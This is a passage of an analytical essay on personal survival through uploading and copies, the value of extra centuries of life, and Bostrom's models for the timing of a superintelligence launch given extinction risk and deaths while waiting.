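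Gustafsson and Kosonen also describe "biological uploading", which builds a new human body and brain from the scan, like the replica on Mars, and so avoids the worry about machine consciousness. On the psychological view, it could be as good as a digital upload. A replica made of new matter probably wouldn't share the original stream of consciousness, so for the phenomenal view they suggest splitting the brain and completing each half with a replica of the other half.

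Backups could protect an upload from the accidents that would kill an ageless body. David Lewis's *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) discusses a similar scheme from a science-fiction novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body.

The timing of the recording matters. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on Mars for another forty years. When the two talk by video link, the traveller finds the replica's attempts to console him surprisingly unconvincing. Parfit nevertheless argues that the traveller's prospect is much better than ordinary death. Gustafsson and Kosonen, by contrast, think that what matters in survival plausibly runs forward in time, so a replica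 made from an old scan continues the person who entered the scanner but not the person who walked out. On their view, a backup from last year is no use to you now, and you would have a reason to keep making new ones.

### Are two copies better than one?

Someone with a scan of your brain can run it more than once. Parfit's division case suggests that this need not be bad for you. In this thought experiment, surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half a brain, so he would survive if only one half survived. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

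He can't be identical to both people, because they are different people. Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters, and that the original person's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He argues that treating the operation as death would be like treating a drug that doubled your lifespan as death, except that the extra years run side by side. The same result may follow even if only the brain matters. Parfit (1993) discusses Peter Unger's view that to survive you need only enough of your brain to support a minimal mental life, and each half might provide that.

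David Lewis tried to show that identity still matters in survival by claiming that two people were there all along, sharing a body until the operation. Parfit objected that if one of them dies soon afterwards, his only consolation is that someone else survives. Lewis replied that before the split the two share every thought, so neither can want survival for himself alone. They can only want at least one of them to survive, and that desire is satisfied.

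It is a further question whether the copies' well-being adds up. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare three plans for someone about to upload, in which every year is equally good:

| Plan | First copy | Second copy | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | None | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

On the total view, two copies who live three years each are better for you than one who lives four. The average view treats splitting as a lottery in which you have an equal chance of becoming each copy, so it favours the single copy.

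Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for the total view in two steps. A+ gives you everything in A plus another year of good life for a second copy, so it is at least as good as A. B gives the first copy one year less than A+ and the second copy two years more, so B is better than A+ and therefore better than A. The average view conflicts with the first step, since it implies that adding a happy copy can make things worse for you. More strangely, if one copy has a well-being of 13, the average view prefers adding a second copy at −1 to adding two more at 1 each, because the averages are 6 and 5.

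Someone who thinks one good future is all she needs could still reject the second step by valuing a plan by its best copy, which makes A and A+ equally good and B worse than both. But she would then have to be indifferent to whether her other copies were happy or in agony. The total view has its own unwelcome result, which Gustafsson and Kosonen accept. For any number of wonderful copies, a large enough number of copies with lives barely worth living would be better for you. Enough copies that were barely linked to you would also be better than any given number that shared your whole psychology.

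On the total view, growth in the number of copies can make up for each copy's weakening link to the original person. If links weaken by 1% a year, the number of copies has to double only every 69 years to offset this. Each copy would also have a selfish reason to create more, so Gustafsson and Kosonen expect an explosion of copies, limited by computing power. For a person alive today, most of the expected value of her future could then come from a vast number of distant successors. Strong Prudential Longtermism would hold for her if she thought this sufficiently likely and if our actions could affect how well those successors lived.

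One upload per person can't produce stakes on that scale. If all 8.2 billion people alive today had an upload that lasted a million years, and nothing faded, they would live about 8 × 10¹⁵ years in total. That matches the smallest future Greaves and MacAskill consider, but the 10²³ people in a settled Virgo Supercluster would live that many years in total every three seconds. To match that rate, each person alive today would need about 12 trillion copies running at once, or one copy running trillions of times faster than a human brain.

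All those copies would compete for the same computers. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that they could merge as well as split, like Parfit's imaginary beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. A merged mind would remember several earlier lives, so after enough rounds of merging and splitting, nearly everyone would be a successor of nearly everyone who lived before. A person-affecting view would then give weight to most future people, because they would continue the lives of people who exist now. It would come close to the total view in practice, but only because your successors would be hardly more yours than anyone else's.

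Few people can be sure which of these views is right. Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend weighting each by its probability, which favours the views with the largest stakes. Someone who gives a 90% probability to fading at 1% a year and 10% to no fading at all should value an average life of 1,400 years at about 225 years, although she thinks the true figure is probably 93. With trillions of copies, the total view would dominate the calculation even if it had a very small probability. Critics of fanaticism worry about this same reliance on small chances of enormous gains. The total and average views also lack a common unit for comparing the values they assign.

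The final table shows what each view supports for one person, assuming that simulations are conscious and, in the entries that mention copies, that the total view is correct.

| What matters in survival | Value of a life averaging 1,400 years | Value of one upload averaging a million years | Stakes the view can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough of the same brain | 1,400 years | Nothing | A millennium, or several if accidents become rarer |
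| The same stream of consciousness | 1,400 years | A million years, if gradual replacement preserves the stream | Millennia, or far more with uploading |
| Psychological continuity without degrees | 1,400 years | A million years | Millennia, or longtermist size with copies |
| Psychological continuity that fades by 0.1% a year | 590 years | 1,000 years | Centuries, or longtermist size with copies |
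| Psychological continuity that fades by 1% a year | 93 years | 99 years | About a century, or longtermist size with copies |
| Direct connectedness that lasts 137 years | At most 130 years | At most 137 years | About a century, or more with many copies made soon |
| No relation at all | No basic reason to care | No basic reason to care | None |

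## How much extra centuries are worth: arguments and preference studies

Even if a woman alive in 3026 is, in every sense that matters, the same person who was 40 in 2026, her extra centuries add to what she has at stake only if they are worth living. A further 1,400 years could be worth 35 times as much to her as a further 40, or hardly any more, depending on how quickly the value of added years declines.

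### The Makropulos case

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that anyone who lived forever would end up bored with everything or stop being the same person. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. Everything has come to bore her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams starts from what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up. Wanting a comfortable bed for as long as she lives gives her no such reason, because she wouldn't need the bed if she died.

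Williams thinks that if her character stays fixed, she will eventually satisfy or lose all her categorical desires, because only so many things can matter to a person of that character, and an endless life will become tedious. If her character changes enough to give her new categorical desires, the person who enjoys the later centuries may no longer be her, or may care only about things that mean nothing to her now.

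Williams thought that death is usually a misfortune, because most people still have categorical desires when they die. His conclusion is about a life that never ends, but people who didn't age would live 1,400 years on average, and anyone who grew tired of life could stop the treatment, as Makropulos did. Even if everyone lost all interest in life after another 300 years, ending ageing would give them about 270 good years on average at Bostrom's death rate, nearly seven times the forty that people now have left.

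Larry Temkin worries that he would tire of everything, as he has tired of his favourite music. His worry doesn't depend on a theory of character. Gustafsson and Kosonen think we are unlikely to run out of new pleasures, and the supply is large. A woman who read a book a week for 1,400 years would finish about 73,000, fewer than publishers release in a year. It is harder to know whether she would still find new books exciting, or whether each would remind her of many others.

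John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures don't need to be new. He agrees that some give you no reason to repeat them, such as climbing a mountain to prove to yourself that you can. But people enjoy good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives if they leave enough time in between. Someone who ate a favourite dinner once a month for 1,400 years would eat it 16,800 times. That is fewer than the about 29,000 lunches eaten by someone who lives to 80, and most people don't tire of eating lunch.

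If a person's weeks contain enough small pleasures, such as looking forward to dinner, she has a reason to want more weeks, even though no single pleasure would be reason enough. A defender of Williams could say that looking forward to dinner is no reason to go on living, but that seems too demanding.

Forgetting would also help, since she could enjoy a novel as if it were new after two centuries. But it would weaken her links to her earlier self. She would therefore face a milder form of Williams's dilemma, because she would have to forget enough to stay interested without forgetting so much that she was no longer the same person.

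Makropulos is also an unusually discouraging example. The people she loved grew old and died while she stayed 42, and she had to keep changing her name to hide her secret. If ageing had ended for everyone, she could have kept her friends.

### What death takes away

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because it is absent while we are alive and we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, death harms neither the people who die waiting for superintelligence nor the victims of an AI catastrophe. A person-affecting view would then give no reason to hurry or to be careful, apart from avoiding pain and fear.

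Most philosophers who disagree with Epicurus accept some version of the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for someone because it deprives her of good life that she would otherwise have had:

harm of dying = value of the life she would have had − value of the life she had.

A woman who dies of pneumonia at 80, but would otherwise have lived to 88, loses eight years. If a cure for ageing would have reached her before she was 88, she loses about 1,400 years, far more than a child who dies today loses if no cure is coming. Deaths just before a cure arrives would therefore be among the worst in history, even if the victims never knew what they had missed.

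Some people find it hard to accept that dying at 80 is bad, because it is normal and we don't usually pity someone for not living to 800. Nagel replied that something can be normal and still be bad. If everyone had to spend their last six months in agony, the agony would be just as terrible even though it was inevitable.

The deprivation account gives a way to compare two lives, but not a way to judge how good the longer one would be. If Williams was right about Makropulos, death deprived her of nothing. Nagel himself was more hopeful. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he observed that if he had to choose between dying in five minutes and living for another week, he would always choose the week, and concluded that he would be glad to live for ever. This follows only if every later week would be as welcome as the next one, which Williams denied. But Nagel's argument does illustrate the difference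 between choosing an age to die in advance and being ready to die when that age arrives.

### Full cups and fair innings

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a life is more or less complete after about seventy years. Dying earlier is bad, but living much longer adds little. Ending ageing would then be worth only about one extra year to a 30-year-old, by making her less likely to die before 70. A 75-year-old would gain almost nothing from the extra years, though she might still value better health.

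The similar-sounding "fair innings" view concerns fairness. Its supporters, including the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams, hold that a person who dies young misses out on a fair share of life, so health services should give the young priority. They can accept that a 75-year-old has a great deal to gain from treatment and still think younger patients should come first. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500 too, whereas the cup view would still count a life as full at seventy.

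Bostrom argues that the full cup view confuses age with the troubles that now come with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. People understandably see little value in more years like that. But if they had youthful health, and their friends and family could expect to stay alive too, it is hard to see why a year should lose its value just because they had already lived seventy.

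He adds that many very old people want to go on living even in poor health. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American hospitals and asked each to compare a year in their current state with a shorter time in excellent health. On average, the patients valued a year in their current state the same as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month of the year for excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time.

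The people who would make decisions for these patients, mostly spouses and adult children, often misjudged how much time the patients would give up. One in five overestimated it by at least three months. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up slightly less time than before. Tsevat attributes this to people adapting to illnesses they once thought unbearable.

The patients were choosing between time and health, so their answers don't directly measure how much another year was worth to them. But if life after seventy were worth almost nothing to them, they would have had little reason to be so unwilling to shorten it. The sample probably somewhat overstates how much old people want to live, since Tsevat and colleagues excluded hospice patients and people too ill to interview. Preferences varied widely, and 6% would have chosen two weeks or less of excellent health over a year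 in their current health.

A broader sample was more willing to trade. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) analysed a national survey of older Americans. Respondents thought ten years in imperfect health were worth about 6.9 years in perfect health. Perhaps it is easier to give up three years at the end of a decade than three of the next twelve months. Even so, these people put a substantial value on years that are worth little on the full cup view.

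### How long people say they want to live

The best-known survey on much longer lives is Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013). It asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slow ageing and let them live to at least 120, without promising that they would stay healthy. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people were imagining decades of frailty, so they specified good health. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, did the same in a door-to-door survey in Singapore. The results are very different:

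| Survey | Sample | What people could assume about health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2,012 American adults, by telephone | Slower ageing | 38% would want treatment to reach at least 120; 56% would not |
| Donner and colleagues, main survey | 1,000 Americans, online | Lasting youth of body and mind | 80% chose 120 or longer, and 42% chose to live indefinitely |
| Donner and colleagues, repeat survey | 1,500 people, online | Guaranteed health | 74% wanted to reach 120 or longer |
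| Donner and colleagues, repeat survey | The same 1,500 people | No guarantee | 57% wanted to reach 120 or longer |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 2,003 adults in Singapore | Optimal physical and mental health for ever | About 8% wanted to live past 120; about 65% chose between 60 and 90 |

Health affects how long people want to live. In Donner and colleagues' main survey, about 65% of people chose to die at 85 if only their mind or only their body would stay young. About 70% of them switched to 120 or longer if both would stay young.

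But the choice of sample and question affected survey results at least as much as the promise of health did. In the repeat survey, guaranteeing health raised the share who wanted to reach 120 by 17 percentage points. Without that guarantee, 57% still wanted to, 19 points more than in Pew's survey.

The options researchers offer also affect the result. Donner and colleagues' main survey offered 85, 120, 150 and unlimited life, so someone who wanted to reach 100 had to choose between 85 and 120. When Pew let people name any age, the median answer was 90, and only 9% wanted to live past 100. *To Live or Die* describes a study of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, about a quarter of whom wanted to reach 100.

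Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture explains part of the contrast with America, since other research has found that people in East Asia want shorter lives than people in the West. The 1,500 Japanese people in a 2018 online survey wanted to live to 77 on average, according to *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, below Japan's life expectancy of 81 for men and 87 for women. People who wanted shorter lives were more likely to be anxious about old age, lonely, ill or short of money. Their answers may reflect what they expect old age to be like more than how much they value a healthy year.

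Pew's respondents also seem to have been thinking about more than their own interests. Two thirds expected only the wealthy to get the treatments, and as many feared a strain on natural resources. Among people who thought much longer lives would be bad for society, 83% would refuse the treatment themselves. Someone could refuse it for the sake of others and still expect to enjoy the extra years.

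*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey in which 198 Britons compared possible populations. By 69% to 31%, they preferred a population of two million people who live to 100 over one of 64 million who live to 75, though the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. Their preference for longer lives over more lives began to reverse at about 150 years. The survey is small but gives some support to the idea that people see value in years well beyond seventy.

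All these answers are weak evidence about the value of a 300th or 900th year, because nobody has lived one. More than half of Pew's respondents had never heard of radical life extension before the interview. Among those who had, 45% wanted treatment, compared with 32% of the rest. Learning about the idea may make it more attractive, or people who like the idea may be more likely to read about it.

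People who wanted the treatment were also more than twice as likely as people who didn't to expect average lifespans of 120 by 2050. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, supporters of life extension rated it far more likely, and far more ethical, than students or online workers did. Some people may hope for life extension because they think it is possible, while others may have accepted dying because they think it isn't, and could change their minds if a treatment appeared.

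Preferences shift even over short periods. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study that questioned 50 older people twice, 5 to 16 months apart. They sometimes rated a state of health as worse than death the first time and better than death the second. Preferences also seem to vary with age. In the Pew survey, 19% of younger adults but only 6% of people aged 65 or over gave an ideal lifespan of 78 years or less. This may be partly because people who want short lives die younger. The 25-year Japanese study in *How Long Would You Like to Live?* found higher death rates among such people, which unhealthy habits partly explained.

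What people say about long life is related to how they live, but sometimes only loosely. In Singapore, people who wanted longer lives were no more willing than others to take drugs to optimise their health.

### How quickly the value of added years falls

Someone can want to live for 1,400 years and still care less about the last ten than about the next ten. Economists describe this with a concave utility function, a curve that keeps rising but becomes less steep. In one common version, the value of living for *x* more years is proportional to

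*x*^(1 − γ),

where γ, the curvature, measures how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts the same.

Health economists have estimated this curve from people's choices between lives of different lengths. Bostrom cites studies that typically put γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and uses 0.26 as his main figure. He applies the curve to years that he has already adjusted for quality and discounted for time, but it is easier to see the effect with ordinary years. Compared with 40 more years, 1,400 more years are worth

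(1,400 / 40)^0.74 = 35^0.74 ≈ 13.9 times as much.

If every year counted equally, 1,400 years would be worth 35 times as much as 40. The diminishing value of later years therefore removes about 60% of the advantage, but the 1,400th year still adds about 40% as much value as the 40th. The following table compares this view with the others for a 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 70.

| How extra years lose value | Value of 1,400 more years, compared with 40 |
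|---|---|
| They don't | 35 times |
| Curvature of 0.15 | 20 times |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 14 times |
| Curvature of 0.35 | 10 times |
| Total boredom after 300 years | 7 times |
| The cup is full at 70 | About the same |

Ending ageing is almost worthless only on the full cup view. On the other views, it makes a person's future many times more valuable, but the diminishing value of extra years also makes her more cautious about risking the years she already has. In Bostrom's models, this caution makes the best date for launching superintelligence later.

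The estimates may not apply to such long lives. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. A curvature of 0.26 fits this, because doubling the remaining lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, and a 50% chance of that is worth less than the life they already have. But it also implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying now and living for more than about another 102 years, which many people would surely refuse.

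If she would refuse even for a prize of 1,400 years, her curvature must be at least 0.8, and the longer life is worth at most twice as much to her as the shorter one. Some people might refuse for other reasons, such as having small children, so this test could exaggerate how fast years lose value for them. Still, it suggests that the estimates in the table, which come from choices about ordinary lifespans, may overstate the value of very long ones.

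The shape of the curve matters even more for still longer lives. On the scale that protects a person from the devil's trades, where *n* more years are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000), 1,400 more years are worth about 15 times as much as 40, compared with 14 times on Bostrom's curve. But a billion more years are worth only 26 times as much as 40 on that scale, and about 300,000 times as much on Bostrom's. We can hardly determine from survey data on ordinary lifespans which curve is right for such long lives, and claims about enormous personal stakes depend on the answer.

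### Do older people want faster AI?

Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying within ten years, compared with about 21% for a 70-year-old, so she risks less by waiting for safer AI.

A recent American poll only slightly supports this prediction. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

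That is the direction Bostrom predicts, but only a minority of older people can have wanted AI to speed up. About three in ten American adults are 60 or over. Even if everyone who answered "too slow" were in that group, they would make up only about 27% of it. So at least seven in ten older Americans think the pace is about right or too fast, or have no opinion.

The difference between age groups may also have nothing to do with life expectancy. In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and younger Americans are more likely to be Democrats. Young people also have more working years ahead, and about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to protect workers. The question was about AI in general, so people could answer it without thinking about superintelligence or a cure for ageing.

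Bostrom expects stated preferences to differ from self-interest for several reasons. Old and young people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or how good life would be afterwards. Relatives may choose for each other's sake, so a grandmother may prefer slower AI development and her grandchildren faster. Some people care about future generations, and others may misjudge their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable.

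More basically, the prediction depends on older people wanting the longer lives that haste might bring, and in the Pew survey they wanted them least. Among people aged 65 or over, 31% would choose treatment to reach 120, compared with 43% of those aged 30 to 49. However, Pew asked about treatment that slows ageing, which would do little for someone who is already 75, whereas Bostrom has in mind a return to youthful health. To test his prediction properly, pollsters would have to describe that prospect and the risk of catastrophe, and ask people of different ages how long they would be willing to wait.

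## Models of when to launch superintelligence

Someone who would value centuries of extra life still has to decide how much danger from AI to accept for them, and how long to wait for that danger to fall. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models this decision mathematically. He counts only people alive now and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

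Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas people who never build superintelligence will all die of something else. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. Her best choice depends on how likely the operation is to kill her, how long and how well she would live afterwards, how fast her heart is failing, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Each of these factors corresponds to a number in his models. The comparison leaves out that whoever launches a superintelligence, unlike the patient, decides for everyone.

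### Launch now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if the launch goes well and none if it kills everyone. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, perhaps because medicine could cure many diseases but not ageing, the limit would be about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those years were also twice as good as life is now.

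The model compares only life expectancy, so its 97% figure is not a measure of how much risk people would accept. At that risk, launching gives each person a 97% chance of dying today and a 3% chance of living for another 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they already have, but hardly anyone would take the gamble. Bostrom wrote in reply to a reader that it would risk being "highly misleading" to say that the model shows such a risk to be acceptable. If someone would refuse a coin flip between dying now and living for 1,400 years, the highest risk they would accept is below 50%.

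### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, because a launch can come later, when researchers have made it safer. Bostrom's timing model weighs this gain in safety against the deaths that occur in the meantime. People die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one:

*m*₀ = 1/40 = 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.07% a year.

The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If it falls by 5% a year, for example, *r* is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is then

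*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the years of life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years of life that follow if it does.

To find the best date, consider waiting one more year when the probability of catastrophe is *p*. The wait costs a person *m*₀(1 − *p*), the chance that she dies during the year although the launch would have gone well. It gains her *rp*, the amount by which the risk falls. She also gets to live through the year itself, which adds *m*₁, because one year is 1/1,400 of the prize. The gains equal the cost when

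*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), which means that *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People maximise their life expectancy by launching when the risk has fallen to this level, or at once if it is already lower.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The formula then gives a launch at a risk of 32%, after 8.8 years, and a life expectancy of 774 years. We calculated the results of some other dates for comparison:

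| Wait | Chance of living until the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of getting the long life | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 8.8 years | 80% | 32% | 55% | 774 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 18% | 50% | 713 years |
| 40 years | 37% | 6% | 34% | 507 years |

The best date to launch is after 8.8 years, which still carries a 32% risk of extinction. Other dates are not much worse. Waiting 20 years instead reduces people's life expectancy by about 8% and lowers the risk of extinction to 18%.

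Someone who cares even a little about humanity's survival, apart from her own, could favour a much longer wait before launching superintelligence. A reader of Bostrom's paper tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would do best to wait eight months. Accepting the sacrifice would lengthen the wait to 11 years and, by our calculation, reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. If the risk started at 50%, the same sacrifice would lengthen the wait from 8.8 years to about 22.

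Few people think the risk is as high as 50%, though the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about that level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% for a wider range of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of human control, and notes that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. In the simple model, if safety improves by 5% a year, launching immediately is better at either of these lower figures, since both are below the 32% threshold. Waiting would be worthwhile only if safety improved by more than 13% a year from a starting risk of 15%, or by more than 37% a year from a starting risk of 5%.

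The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for other combinations:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
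| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14 years instead of 31 in the row for 1%, a mistake that the same reader noticed.)

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. If the risk starts at 50%, no constant rate of progress makes it worth waiting for more than about ten years. The advice to launch at once when safety isn't improving comes from the same arithmetic as the 97% limit and warrants the same suspicion.

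### Why the size of the prize hardly matters

Bostrom told another reader that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". The reader had complained that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. That turns out to be wrong. We varied the prize in the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Best wait | Risk at launch |
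|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 30 years | 11% |
| 100 years | 18 years | 20% |
| 200 years | 12.6 years | 26% |
| 400 years | 10.3 years | 29% |
| 1,400 years | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Unlimited | 8.2 years | 33% |

The best launch date differs by almost 20 years depending on whether success would give people 60 years or 400. Beyond a few centuries, additional years make almost no difference, because a longer life raises the stakes of waiting and of launching equally. Doubts about whether anyone could survive for 1,400 years therefore matter much less to the choice of date than doubts about whether superintelligence would end ageing at all.

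Someone who holds the total view would still accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about five months when the risk is low, because about 1% of people die in that time.

The ten-million-year figure leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that risk against the risk of launching, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. We get a similar result by replacing a person's risk of death in Bostrom's formula with humanity's risk of extinction. If causes other than AI have a combined 7% chance of destroying humanity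 each century, the best policy is to wait about 70 years, until the risk from AI has fallen from 50% to 1.4%. People alive today who care only about their own lives would launch 61 years earlier, at a risk 23 times as high.

Binder also worried that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles. Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a discovery cuts the starting risk from 50% to 40% overnight. People should still launch when the risk falls to 32%, so they launch about four years sooner and face the same danger as before. They are better off because fewer of them die while they wait, but humanity's chance of survival is unchanged.

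### How fast people die while they wait

Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives the correct remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. In his model, 20% of people die during a wait of 8.8 years, compared with about 6% at the current rate.

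This makes a large difference because the case for hurrying depends on those deaths. With *m*₀ at 0.76% and everything else the same, we find the best wait grows from 8.8 years to about 28, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 12%. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies about 17 months of delay instead of five. If the risk is 15% now and falls by 5% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting almost five years.

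But a wait of 28 years is too long for people alive today, because their death rate will rise as they age. The formula for the best launch date still works if *m*₀ is the death rate at launch. For example, if that rate rose to 1.2% after 20 years, the best wait would be 20 years, with a risk of 18%. So a more realistic pattern of deaths plausibly makes the best wait at least twice as long as in the simple model.

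### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next adds three features of people's preferences. People may care less about later years simply because they are later. Life after a successful launch may be much better as well as longer. And each extra year may add less value than the one before. We applied his formulas to the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, using his death rate of 2.5%:

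| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| As above, and extra years lose value with a curvature of 0.26 | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting at a yearly rate ρ changes the risk at which people should launch to

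*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*).

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 years of present life, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. The long life is less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% without discounting to 44%. Someone whose connection to her future self weakens by about 3% a year should discount in the same way, even if she is perfectly patient.

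Discounting can also produce very long waits. At a 3% discount rate, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 142 years. Only about 3% of today's population would still be alive by then at the death rate he assumes, so for existing people this is nearly the same as never launching.

People have more reason to launch early if life afterwards would be twice as good. Without discounting, the doubling shortens the wait only from 8.8 years to 8.5, because the gain from a longer life was already very large. With discounting, it shortens the wait from 15.3 years to 5.7, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for a better life. Discounting therefore delays the launch if superintelligence would only make life longer, but can bring it forward if life would also be much better. Bostrom presents the doubling as an illustration and doesn't derive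 it from evidence, so the size of this effect is also only illustrative.

Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once. As the quality of life after the launch rises, the risk at which people should launch approaches a ceiling of

(*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*),

which is 52% in this case. Above the ceiling, safety improves faster than death and impatience reduce the value of the prize, so it is better to wait however wonderful the prize is.

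Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with the health economists' curve. At his main curvature of 0.26, this adds about three years to the wait before launch. A curvature of 0.8, far above what those economists find, would make the wait about 15 years. He also tries an exponential curve, which puts a ceiling on the value of a life, and gets broadly similar dates.

With all three features included, the rate of safety progress largely determines how much risk people should accept at launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, they should launch when the risk is about 21%, whether the risk started at 50% or 99%. If safety improves by 50% a year, they should launch at about 4%.

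These additions make the death rate less important, but it still matters a good deal. With discounting and doubled quality of life, using a death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5% lengthens the wait from 5.7 years to 13.5.

### A pause just before launch

Bostrom divides the wait before launch into two phases, because a superintelligence can't be launched until it exists and safety research may not progress at a constant rate. In the first phase, researchers work with weaker systems. The second begins when a superintelligence is ready to launch and lasts as long as its developers choose to hold it back.

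He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of this pause. Researchers could study the actual system, observe it under controlled conditions, and use its abilities to help with their work. After they had solved the easier problems, progress would slow. In his numerical examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5 or 10% a year for five years, and finally 2% a year.

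On this schedule, the first 3.6 months of the pause would cut the risk by 30%, and the first 1.3 years would nearly halve it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year for the five years until the system is ready, it will be 39% at that point. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is then 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and five years if it starts at 95%.

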